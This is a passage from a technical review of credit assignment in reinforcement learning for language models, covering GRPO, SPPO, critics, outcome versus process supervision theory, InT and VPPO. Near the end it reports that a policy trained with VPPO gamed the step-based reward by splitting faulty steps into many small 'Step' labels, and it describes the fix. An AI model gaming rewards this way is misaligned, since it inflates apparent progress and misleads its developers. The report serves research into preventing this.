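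Giving the tokens of the shared opening +1/6 in each of the three responses would have the same effect. That 1/6 is the success rate among responses with that opening, 2/3, minus the group mean of 1/2. GRPO therefore gives the shared opening the same credit it would get if it were scored as a separate step with a Monte Carlo estimate.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan, 2025) proves that this holds for every group. The proof replaces each token's reward with the average reward of all responses in the group that are identical up to and including that token, which leaves the total loss unchanged. It assumes that every token in the group has equal weight in the loss, and that training updates the policy only once per batch, so clipping has no effect.

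To measure how often responses share text, Sullivan trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had this kind of partial overlap, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. However, two responses count as overlapping even if they share only their first word. The shared portion grew during training as accuracy levelled off. If a 20,000-token response departs from the others after its first paragraph, nearly every token still gets the plain outcome score.

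Since the loss is identical, the theorem adds no information about which steps were good. But it shows that outcome credit is less crude than it looks, because a bad step that several responses share already gets a lower score than a good one. Sullivan suggests that explicit PRMs may therefore be of little use with GRPO, but long responses seem to overlap too little to support this.

Sullivan also considers it a defect that GRPO counts a shared piece of text once for every response that contains it. A version that corrects for this trained about twice as fast. But the average update follows the gradient of expected reward because each step counts as often as the policy takes it, so the correction gives up some of that guarantee.

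### Where GRPO departs from the unbiased form

The averaging argument holds exactly when credit equals the reward minus a baseline that does not depend on the response. GRPO differs from this form in several ways, most of which change only how much weight each problem gets.

The group mean includes the response's own reward. Subtracting this mean gives a credit (G − 1)/G times as large as subtracting the mean reward of the other responses would, where G is the group size. With groups of 16, every credit is 1/16 smaller, which is equivalent to a slightly lower learning rate.

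Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and the group is large, the credit is

√((1 − p)/p) for a correct response, and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one

Dividing by the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward multiplies the average update for a problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's probability of solving it. This factor is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, so problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves count for more. In effect, the policy maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over problems instead of the average of p. For any single problem, the average update still points in the direction that raises p.

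Groups in which every response is right, or every response is wrong, contribute nothing to training. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group mean is a biased baseline among the remaining groups. With a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, 43% of groups contain no correct response, and the average success rate in the others is 0.18. A correct response then gets an average credit of 0.79 instead of 0.9. On easy problems, wrong responses get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

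Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy learns too little from hard problems. The advantage is biased, but this does not change the direction of the average update for a problem, because the missing groups would have added nothing to it. The shortfall from 0.9 to 0.79 also comes only from the factor (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 here. Their remedy adjusts the weights according to each problem's difficulty and the policy's past results, and improved GRPO and its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This may show that weighting problems differently is useful, whether or not it corrects a bias.

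Length is a more serious problem. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong response of 20,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets. Because this weight depends on the response itself, it can change what the policy learns, in this case to favour long failures over short ones. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers introduced Dr. GRPO to correct an optimisation bias and to stop artificial growth in response length. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a report from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes another solution: dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally.

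The sampling procedure can introduce bias as well. In large training runs, other jobs or hardware failures often interrupt the generation of a response. Short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the interrupted ones would leave too many short responses in the training data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a system that saves every token as the model writes it, so an interrupted response can continue from where it stopped.

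### SPPO: the response as a single action

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a single score to PPO itself. Its critic takes only the problem as input and predicts the chance of success. Every token then gets the same credit, the reward minus that prediction, R − V(problem). This is close to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, but the critic supplies the baseline, so training needs only one response per problem.

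They were motivated by a pattern they call the tail effect. They plotted an ordinary PPO critic's predictions over correct and wrong responses. The two curves overlapped through most of the reasoning and separated only near the end, and ten more randomly chosen problems showed the same pattern. They argue that such a critic assigns credit by position instead of contribution, because credit shrinks towards zero as a correct response approaches its answer.

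It is correct for credit to shrink once the answer is practically settled, because the remaining tokens have almost no advantage. The critic fails in the middle of the response, where it cannot distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. This would make its step credit useless at λ=0, but the team ran PPO at λ=1, where such errors cancel on average.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. ReMax and RLOO also give the whole response one score.

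| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.96% | 52.49% |
| PPO | 44.06% | 56.44% |
| RLOO | 46.15% | 57.02% |
| ReMax | 46.74% | 57.09% |
| GRPO, eight responses per problem | 47.08% | 57.44% |
| SPPO | 48.06% | 58.11% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | not tested | 58.56% |

All the methods that gave the whole response a single score beat PPO at both model sizes. SPPO's lead over GRPO is less convincing, because most of it comes from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where SPPO was about four points ahead on both models. On each of the other four benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most 1.3 points. SPPO has a clearer advantage in speed, as the team reports that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast.

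It is less clear why PPO did badly. Its performance collapsed on the smaller model, and the team stopped the run after 500 steps. Training PPO's critic with the same loss function as SPPO's did not help. The team concludes that the single score made the difference. But PPO at λ=1 and SPPO have the same average update, so the cause must be noise or the difficulty of training a critic on every prefix. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained well with PPO at λ=1, so PPO does not always collapse at that setting. In the TPPO experiments, SPPO did only about as well as ordinary PPO.

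The team also argues that variance grows with response length under PPO but not under SPPO. At λ=1, both methods compute a token's credit as the outcome minus a prediction, so the variance of that credit is limited in both. Both also add up one term per token in the update, so SPPO's gradient, too, gets noisier as responses get longer.

SPPO's critic was a fairly crude baseline. On 200 problems, its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the measured success rates. It predicted about 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and about 0.8 for problems it almost always solved. On a problem the policy never solves, each response therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5 on every token, where GRPO would give zero. This adds noise, but the policy still improved, as the averaging argument predicts for a poor baseline.

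### In-context value learning: a better critic reverses the result

If fine-grained credit fails because of systematic errors, it should succeed with a sufficiently accurate critic. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest test of this so far in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. They trained the same model with an ordinary critic and with a much better one, using each at both λ=0.99 and λ=0.

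The policy generates 32 responses to each problem, and a program grades them. To predict the value of a prefix from one response, the better critic reads that prefix along with the other responses and their rewards. The average of those rewards indicates how hard the problem is for this policy, and the finished responses can show where similar reasoning led. The critic needs the other responses only during training, so the policy works as usual afterwards.

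The extra information given to the critic must not depend on what the policy writes next. If the critic were given the rest of the response and its reward, it would predict the outcome exactly, and R − V would be zero for every token. Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic to confirm this. Its training loss fell to zero, and its predictions were uncorrelated with those of the working critic.

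Other responses helped the critic more than the correct answer did. The answer shows what counts as success, but not how often this policy succeeds. On competition problems, the critic's loss fell by about 10% each time the number of responses it read doubled.

To measure the accuracy of the predicted values within a response, the team took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 responses and sampled eight continuations from each point. The table gives the mean squared error.

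| Part of the response | Ordinary critic | Critic with other responses |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ordinary critic was very poor in the middle third. Always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.25, because no value is more than 0.5 away from that prediction. The better critic was still inaccurate there, with a typical error of about 0.35, although up to 0.03 of its squared error could come from using only eight continuations. But an error that stays the same from one prefix to the next cancels in the change in value, so this table does not directly measure the quality of credit at λ=0.

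The training results show the effect of that credit:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.48% | 72.35% | 45.55% | 80.89% |
| GRPO | 18.96% | 79.60% | 58.05% | 84.95% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ=0.99 | 17.29% | 78.90% | 55.08% | 83.76% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ=0 | 11.46% | 71.50% | 47.81% | 80.38% |
| PPO, better critic, λ=0.99 | 16.56% | 79.75% | 57.42% | 83.53% |
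| PPO, better critic, λ=0 | 29.27% | 84.65% | 70.31% | 86.85% |

Whether token-level credit helped or harmed depended on the critic. With the ordinary critic, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 eliminated most of the gain from training. With the better critic, the same change nearly doubled accuracy on the AIME and put the policy ten points above GRPO. At λ=0.99, the two critics gave similar results.

At λ=0.99, the outcome's weight falls below 1% about 460 tokens before the end of a response, and credit before that point comes almost entirely from the critic. Manvi and colleagues' description of this setting as relying on actual outcomes is therefore true only for short responses. This makes GRPO the proper comparison for pure outcome credit, and the better critic at λ=0 beat GRPO on all four benchmarks.

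The experiment was limited to one model with 1.7 billion parameters and to mathematics problems. The team trained the critic once, computed all its predictions in advance, and trained the policy on just 1,024 responses. The policy therefore had little chance to drift away from the kind of responses the critic was trained on or to exploit the critic's errors, which is how fixed PRMs failed in longer runs.

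The comparison with GRPO also favours the new method, because its critic may have used many more graded responses. Each of PPO's 1,024 responses came from a different problem, and the team chose problems with both correct and wrong responses in their groups. If the critic was given all 31 other responses to each problem, its predictions used about 32,000 graded responses, in addition to its training data. GRPO used only 1,024. The result shows that accurate credit can help the policy learn much more from each response it trains on, but not yet that this takes less compute than generating more responses and using GRPO.

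### What each method costs

Every way of assigning credit has its own costs in computation, labels and tuning.

| Credit from | Extra model | Extra sampling | Extra labels | What needs care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | A group of responses per problem | None | Group size, clipping, weights for length and difficulty |
| SPPO | Critic, possibly small | None | None | Training the critic |
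| PPO with an ordinary critic | Critic, usually as large as the policy | None | None | λ, value pretraining, the critic's targets |
| VinePPO | None | Several continuations per step | None | Step boundaries, number of continuations |
| PRM | PRM | Continuations, if they supply the labels | Step labels | How to combine scores, their weight, reward hacking |
| In-context value learning | Critic with a very long context | A group of responses per problem | None | Keeping the critic up to date |

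*Odysseus* (2026), which trains a model to play video games over more than 100 turns, notes that a large critic that makes a prediction for every token nearly doubles memory and computation. It instead uses a small critic that makes one prediction per turn. SPPO's small critic reduced memory use by only 12.8%, because the policy and its responses still took up most of the memory. *QwenLong-L1.5* describes PPO with a value network as computationally prohibitive for very long inputs.

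A critic takes up memory, and a poor one also adds noise to the credit. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, points out that this happens when the critic's explained variance is negative. The team pretrained its critic for one pass over a set of tasks before the main run.

GRPO doesn't need a critic, but it needs many more responses, and some of them are wasted. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct response and provide no training signal. GRPO also needs tuning. *APPO* (2026) lists four changes that ByteDance made in DAPO because GRPO's training was unstable and the policy's token choices became too uniform. DAPO loosened the limit on raising token probabilities, changed how problems are selected, weighted every token equally, and modified the reward for overlong responses.

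PRMs also require step labels, and they may need new ones if they have to be retrained as the policy improves. A program that checks answers doesn't need retraining, because the correct answer to a problem stays the same.

### What large training runs use

For reasoning, published reports on large models mostly describe outcome credit without a critic. *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, describes joint training on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. Each response gets a binary reward, and GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of 32 and divides by the standard deviation. When training the same model as an agent for coding and search, the company subtracts the mean but skips the division.

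DeepSeek, which also used GRPO for the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4, has changed how it scores responses that no program can check. The policy itself now judges each response by writing an evaluation against a set of criteria, replacing a reward model that output only a number. DeepSeek also trains this judging ability with reinforcement learning.

*QwenLong-L1.5* applies one score to an even longer process. Its model can read documents of up to four million tokens in pieces, updating a written memory after each piece. The reward depends only on the final answer, and every memory update gets the same credit.

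Critics are more common in recent work on agents, whose tasks can take dozens of actions. *T1* uses PPO with a critic but sets λ to 1, so the critic serves only as a baseline. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, goes further by giving its PPO critic hindsight information that the policy lacks while it works. The report names coarse credit assignment as one of the main problems in training agents on long tasks. Its model ranked second to Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of software engineering in real code repositories, but that result reflects the whole training process, including more than 100,000 coding environments, so it is weak evidence about the critic alone.

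Companies that keep their methods secret may use quite different ones. Even among public methods, popularity is weak evidence of which one trains the best model, because developers also choose outcome credit because it is simpler and costs less. These developers still use some token-level signals. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both went through a final stage of distillation, in which teacher models supplied a signal for every token.

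## Whether outcome supervision needs more data in theory

Grading every step of a 20-step response yields 20 judgements instead of the one from grading only its answer, so a model should need far fewer responses to learn from. The random drift that outcome credit causes on unimportant choices seems to confirm this, but a better method might learn more from the same outcomes. To compare the two kinds of supervision independently of the method, theorists ask how many responses the best possible learner would need under each.

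In a simple guessing game, the amount of data a learner needs depends heavily on the feedback it gets. A response has n steps with two options each, and the learner must find the one right option for each step. If it gets a grade for each step, one response is enough. If it gets only the number of right steps, there are n + 1 possible totals, so each response provides at most log₂(n + 1) bits. The full solution contains n bits, so the learner needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) responses, or five for 20 steps. If it learns only whether all 20 steps were right, it may have to try about a million combinations.

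### Learning step rewards from totals

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision if the data have good coverage. The extra factor is at most a power of the number of steps, H, such as H³, rather than an exponential such as 2ᴴ.

In the main setting, the learner has a fixed set of responses from an old policy and must find a better policy without sampling more. Each step has a reward, and the rewards in a response add up to a total between 0 and 1. The data include each step's reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

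Coverage describes how well data collected with an old policy represent the situations that a new policy would meet. State-level coverage compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action. It is measured by C, the largest ratio of the new policy's frequency to the old one's, and a smaller C means better coverage. Response-level coverage compares the probabilities of whole responses instead, and it can be much worse. Suppose a task has 100 steps with two options each, and the state is just the step number. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first option, C is 2, but the ratio for the whole response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

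An outcome label describes a whole response, so learning from outcomes might seem to require response-level coverage. Jia and colleagues show that state-level coverage is enough. Their method fits step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, then passes them to any algorithm that expects process supervision. For any new policy, the score that the fitted rewards predict differs from the true one by at most about

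√(H³ · C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

where N is the number of responses, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes about H³ · C · log(|R|/δ)/ε² responses. Even with step rewards, the hardest cases require at least about C/ε². When Jia and colleagues compared their guarantee with that of a similar algorithm for step rewards, they found a gap of H³. They leave open how much of this gap is real.

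The main obstacle in the proof is that errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. If the rewards are 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at another, the total is right on the old data but may be wrong for a policy that combines steps differently. The proof limits this problem for states that the old policy visited often. Different beginnings lead to such a state, and what follows depends only on the state, so later errors cannot consistently cancel errors that differ between beginnings. If the totals are nearly always right, the error accumulated before the state must therefore be nearly the same for every beginning, and a new policy's route to the state hardly matters. States where this fails must be rare in the old data, and the new policy reaches them at most C times as often as the old one did.

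This argument is much weaker for text. The state is the whole prefix, so each state can be reached in only one way, and the last state contains the full response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-level coverage then essentially reduces to response-level coverage. If a new policy makes every token of some response just 1% more likely, the ratio reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. The guarantees for process supervision contain the same C, so the comparison still holds, but both kinds of supervision may need an impossible amount of data. The theorem would be more useful if many prefixes could count as the same state, such as all those that establish the same facts.

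The definition of the step rewards also matters, because the theorem compares recording the reward for each step with recording only the total. If only the final answer is rewarded, every earlier step has a reward of zero, and the two datasets contain the same information. If each correct step gets a reward of one, the total is the number of correct steps, which an answer checker does not measure. Human step labels can add information that the outcome lacks. For example, a model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and only a step label would record that the method is invalid.

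### Advantages and values as step rewards

A researcher who can check answers and sample continuations can also build step rewards from outcomes. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages under any policy μ are valid step rewards, because the policy that maximises their expected sum also maximises the true reward. This is again potential-based shaping, with the value under μ as the potential.

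A two-step example from the same paper shows that values lack this property. The first step goes left or right. On the left, the second step earns 1 or 0, and on the right it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ goes left and always takes the worse second step. In the table, the policy in training takes the better one.

| First step | True reward | Sum of values under μ | Sum of advantages under μ |
|---|---|---|---|
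| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained to maximise the summed values goes right and loses a third of the possible reward. The sum counts the reward twice, first as the expected reward after the first step and then as the reward itself. Advantages avoid this because each one subtracts the reward expected under μ.

The result does not justify crediting each step only with its own advantage under a fixed μ. Going right has the higher advantage at the first step (1/2 versus 0), but going left has the higher total over both steps. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the advantages are estimated. If their typical error is e, the trained policy can fall short of the best one by up to 2H√C · e, even if training finds the best policy for the estimated rewards. With 1,000 steps (H = 1,000) and perfect coverage (C = 1), an error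 of 0.0005 per step allows a shortfall of 1, which is the entire range of the reward.

### A claimed gap of n/ln n

Guo (2026) claims in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, that a learner trained to verify n-step responses, rather than write them, needs on the order of n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. The value of n/ln n is about 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100.

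The argument uses a family of n models that are equally accurate but have different weak points. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of error at every step except one weak step, where the chance is 4%, and any error spoils the answer. With 20 steps, every model is right about 65% of the time. Step labels show directly which step is weak. Because the success rate is the same wherever the weak step is, a learner with outcome labels has to search for patterns that link the content of the steps to the results. Guo argues that this search accounts for the factor n/ln n. The gap requires that models can reach the same answers through different intermediate steps, which the thesis calls chain non-redundancy.

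The thesis does not prove this rate. Its upper bound on the error with step labels and its lower bound on the error with outcome labels both contain the factor n, which cancels in the comparison and leaves only a ratio of logarithms. The longer proof in the appendix shows that the error with outcome labels is at least about 1/log T times the error with step labels, where T is the number of examples. Since 1/log T is below 1 for large T, this does not even establish that outcome labels are worse. The rate is still plausible, because the guessing game produces a gap of at least n/log₂(n + 1).

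Guo also reports an experiment on MATH problems in which outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples. The formula predicts 5.4 for the experiment's average response length of 14.3 steps. But a ratio measured at only one average length cannot distinguish n/ln n from, say, n/3.

The prediction of 5.4 assumes perfect step labels. If each label flips at random with probability η, the measured difference between good and bad steps shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so Guo multiplies the advantage of step labels by (1 − 2η)². For η = 6.5%, the middle of the range that Guo gives for PRM800K, (1 − 2η)² is 0.76, which lowers the prediction from 5.4 to 4.1. By the same formula, step labels lose all of their advantage at 20 steps when about 31% of them are wrong. Some of the Monte Carlo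 labels described earlier had higher error rates.

The correction is too small when true errors are rare, because random flips then add most of the variance in the labels. In the example above, distinguishing the 4% step from a 2% step takes nearly four times as many labels at η = 6.5% as it would without noise, whereas the formula implies only 1.3 times as many.

### A proven exponential gap

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a much larger gap in a problem with only two steps. The learner must find a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. The reward for the first step rises as the guess gets closer to the hidden direction, but the reward for the second step falls by the same amount. The total is therefore 2/3 for every wrong guess and slightly higher for the right one.

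With step rewards, the learner finds out whether each guess is closer than the last, and the number of attempts it needs grows only as d². With only the total reward, it has to try candidates until it finds the right one, and the number of candidates grows exponentially. At 100 dimensions, the construction allows about 640 million candidates.

This shows that the equivalence proved by Jia and colleagues depends on measuring difficulty by coverage. When the step rewards follow a simple pattern, a learner that sees them can succeed without good coverage. This is consistent with their theorem, because no dataset of reasonable size can cover so many candidates.

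### How the results fit together

Even if Guo's rate is right, it is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, as the thesis points out. The theorem treats any factor polynomial in the length of the response as negligible, and Guo's entire effect is a factor of n/ln n, which is smaller than n. The table compares the sizes involved, ignoring constants in the last two columns.

| Steps | Smallest possible gap in the guessing game | Guo's claimed gap | Gap of H³ between the guarantees |
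|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 15 | 22 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 145 | 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 753 | 1,086 | 1 trillion |

The guessing game illustrates this compatibility. When the learner sees the number of right steps and the old policy chose at random, C is 2, so the theorem guarantees a polynomial gap, and a gap does exist. If the learner instead sees only whether every step was right, the state has to record whether all steps so far were right. A random policy gets all 20 steps right about once in a million responses, so C is about a million and the long search is consistent with the theorem.

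Theorists mainly care whether the amount of data needed is polynomial or exponential, but a developer who trains on 1,000-step responses would care a great deal whether outcome supervision needs the same number of responses as process supervision or 145 times as many.

### Changing policies, biased labels and compute

The theorem about totals assumes fixed data, and Guo's proof concerns a verifier that learns from given examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own data, and fitting step rewards to totals can then trap it. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps and a choice between options A and B at the second:

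| Reward function | First step | Second step, A | Second step, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that settles on the false function chooses B, gets the 0.39 that the function predicts, and never learns that A is better. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting rewards and values together and favouring optimistic estimates. With good coverage, their algorithm needs only about H times as many responses as a comparable one with step rewards. It must also solve an optimisation problem that they describe as computationally inefficient, although they give a simpler version for deterministic settings, which include text. Neither version is PPO or GRPO, so the guarantees do not carry over to the usual training methods.

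The correction for label noise covers only random flips, not systematic errors. The theorems also assume that the learner finds the best fit to its data, which gradient training may not do, and they count responses but not the computation needed to label them. Labelling a 20-step response with eight continuations per step takes about as many tokens as writing 76 full responses, each with its own outcome. That outweighs the saving from needing 6.7 times fewer examples. Longer responses do not help, because the computation for labelling grows in proportion to n while the claimed saving grows only as n/ln n. Labels from a judge or an existing PRM can take much less computation, so they could give a net saving if their errors were mostly random.

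## Where outcome credit fails and how it can be refined

Theorems about outcome supervision concern how many labels a learner needs and assume that the labels measure the right thing. But an outcome label can reward faulty reasoning, and more data does not correct this. On hard problems, the label often carries no information.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, trained models on grade-school problems with each kind of feedback. Answer accuracy was about the same, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. But among solutions with correct answers, errors in the steps were rare only when training used process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The best system made such errors in 3.4% of its solutions with correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

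*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) used Claude to check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26% of the responses with right answers. One problem asked how many weighings it takes to find a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The response began by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which reveals nothing because the sides are unequal anyway. It still gave the right answer, two, so an outcome reward would have reinforced the useless weighing along with the rest of the response.

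Ye and colleagues describe the problem with a simple formula. If the policy reasons soundly with probability α, and faulty reasoning reaches the right answer with probability ε, the expected reward is about

α + ε(1 − α)

With ε at 5%, a policy that reasons soundly 80% of the time gets only about 1% of its right answers by luck. If it reasons soundly 1% of the time, it gets 83% of them by luck. This fits the earlier ProcessBench finding that flawed steps are much more common in right-answer solutions to harder problems.

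Outcome training can still improve reasoning, because the expected reward rises with α. In a later audit of right-answer responses to test problems, Claude found flaws in 8% after ordinary GRPO and in 6% after the filtering method that Ye and colleagues propose. The drop from 26% before training to 8% after ordinary GRPO suggests that outcome rewards removed more faulty reasoning than they reinforced on these problems, though the comparison is rough because the two audits may have covered different problems. The risk of reinforcing faulty reasoning is greatest on problems where the policy produces hardly any sound solutions.

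### Groups that teach nothing

For a policy that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that every response in a group gets the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a signal, is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where G is the group size. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 carries no signal 85% of the time. The policy would need 69 responses for an even chance of at least one success, and about 690 at a success rate of 0.1%.

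Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of training problems on which every sampled response failed.

| Model | Problems | Before training | After one epoch of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

The larger model did only slightly better, and a full pass over the data barely reduced the share. Agrawal and colleagues add that many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When every answer in a group is wrong, only this penalty remains, so the update can pull the policy back towards its old behaviour. Groups with only correct answers matter less, because the policy has already learned to solve those problems.

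### Good steps in failed responses

When a response fails, GRPO penalizes the correct steps before the first error as much as the error itself. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) used a PRM to locate the first error in 3,000 failed responses. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average the correct steps before the error made up 34% of the response. *InT* (Yang, Bai et al., 2026) studied harder problems and longer responses, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the errors. More than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step.

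Successful responses that begin the same way offset this penalty on average, but on a hard problem they may be too rare to offset it in any practical number of samples.

The value of these correct openings is less clear. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, Liu and colleagues found that 32 attempts had failed but at least one continuation of a correct opening succeeded. However, they sampled 32 continuations from each opening, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further attempts. On the 334 hard problems of Yang and colleagues, restarting from the correct opening succeeded 0.07% of the time, no better than the 0.10% for starting over. Some of these correct openings may still be dead ends for this policy.

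### Agent tasks and uncheckable answers

Credit assignment is harder still for agents that use tools. Zhang estimates that typical software engineering tasks take 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, where a turn is one response from the model followed by the result of its action. In one set-up, the average was 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Under outcome credit, a wrong choice of tool on the third turn gets the same credit as the dozens of sensible actions after it. In the RAGEN experiments that Zhang describes, agents trained with a single score per task began repeating the same safe actions, a failure known as the echo trap.

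Zhang points out that how bad the noise is depends on the baseline and on how the updates for different actions are related, as well as on length. But the usual remedies are weaker for agents. To restart from the middle of a task, a researcher has to restore files, databases and web sessions as well as the text. A web page may have changed since the first run, or a tool may fail at random. It is also hard to judge a search query before seeing the results, and even a fruitless one may have been the best choice given what the agent knew.

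Some methods therefore concentrate on a few actions. CARL updates the policy only on the actions where it was most uncertain, and according to Zhang it matched full updates while making 72% fewer updates. AgentPRM trains a critic instead of rerunning the environment, and reports needing an eighth as many samples as Monte Carlo labelling. Both results come from the methods' own experiments, and an action the policy is uncertain about may not be an important one.

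Outcome credit also requires an outcome that someone can check. A mathematical proof has no short final answer to match, so a grader has to read the steps to score it. The reward then includes the grader's errors in judging the reasoning, which outcome credit was supposed to avoid. For essays or advice, people can disagree even about the criteria.

### Replacing the first error

Several methods try to get finer credit while keeping the verified outcome. In-context value learning and TPPO use better critics, while PURE and PRIME add learned step scores to the reward. Other recent methods use extra information only to correct, select or redistribute what the outcome already provides.

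InT, short for Intervention Training, is meant for problems that the policy almost never solves. It needs a reference solution to each problem, which many mathematics datasets include, and works as follows:

1. The policy writes a response that turns out to be wrong.
2. The same model compares this response with the reference solution, step by step, and finds the first error.
3. It writes a single replacement step, usually under 200 tokens long. The team discards any replacement that contains the final answer.
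4. The policy samples continuations from the corrected prefix, and the team keeps the correction only if at least one of 32 succeeds.
5. The model trains to reproduce the prefix and the correction, but not the continuation, and then goes through ordinary GRPO.

The method relies on the fact that comparing a response with a known solution is much easier than solving the problem. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts:

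| Starting point for new attempts | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Correct prefix | 0.07% | 31 |
| Correct prefix and the original error | 0.07% | 29 |
| Prefix and a correction written without the reference | 0.17% | 47 |
| Prefix and a correction written with the reference | 1.56% | 80 |
| The same, written by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87% | 101 |

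The original error barely changed the success rate, which was already close to zero. Even a perfect critic would assign it almost no negative credit, and penalising it would barely improve the policy. The useful information is in the correction, and most of that information comes from the reference solution.

The choice of training text also mattered. A model fine-tuned on the prefix and correction solved 202 of 235 problems, but one also fine-tuned on the successful continuation solved only 111. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying complete solutions narrows what the policy explores later.

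After 400 steps of GRPO, the model trained with InT reached 25.6% on a set of 40 Olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench. The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points is over the untrained model, at 11.7%. GRPO alone reached 23.5%, so InT added about two points, or less than one problem. Over all four test benchmarks, the average was 25.1% before training, 32.0% with GRPO and 34.9% with InT and GRPO. (Two of the four count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right.)

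InT also used computation that the GRPO run did not. Testing the corrections took roughly 130,000 continuations, and only 27% of the problems yielded a correction that passed. A correction can pass because of one lucky continuation out of 32, so some of those that passed are probably poor. The team did not compare InT with training on PRM scores, arguing that no high-quality PRM existed for its models.

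### Sparing the correct prefix

Liu and colleagues give failed responses partial credit for the steps before the first error. Their method, VPPO, scores steps with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and treats the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error. All tokens in a correct response get 1, as usual. In a failed response, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average.

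Suppose one of four responses is correct, and the rewarded prefix makes up 34% of the tokens in each of the others. The average token reward is then 0.38. Subtracting this average gives +0.62 for tokens in the correct response, +0.12 for those in the rewarded prefixes, and −0.38 for those after the errors. If all four responses fail, the average is 0.17, so tokens in the prefixes get +0.33 and the rest get −0.17. The method can therefore learn from a group with no correct answer, unlike GRPO.

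The first version rewarded the whole prefix, and the policy soon learned to exploit this. The method recognises steps by labels such as "Step 4", so the policy could split a large faulty step into many small ones, most of which then came before the error. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the last part of each prefix, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. This reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, though they acknowledge that the length is set by trial and error.

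VPPO averaged 1.4 to 1.9 points more than GRPO on eight mathematics benchmarks with three Qwen3 models, and each update took about 1.1 times as long. Adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward did worse than GRPO on all three models. Using the PRM only to locate an error therefore seems safer than using its scores as rewards.

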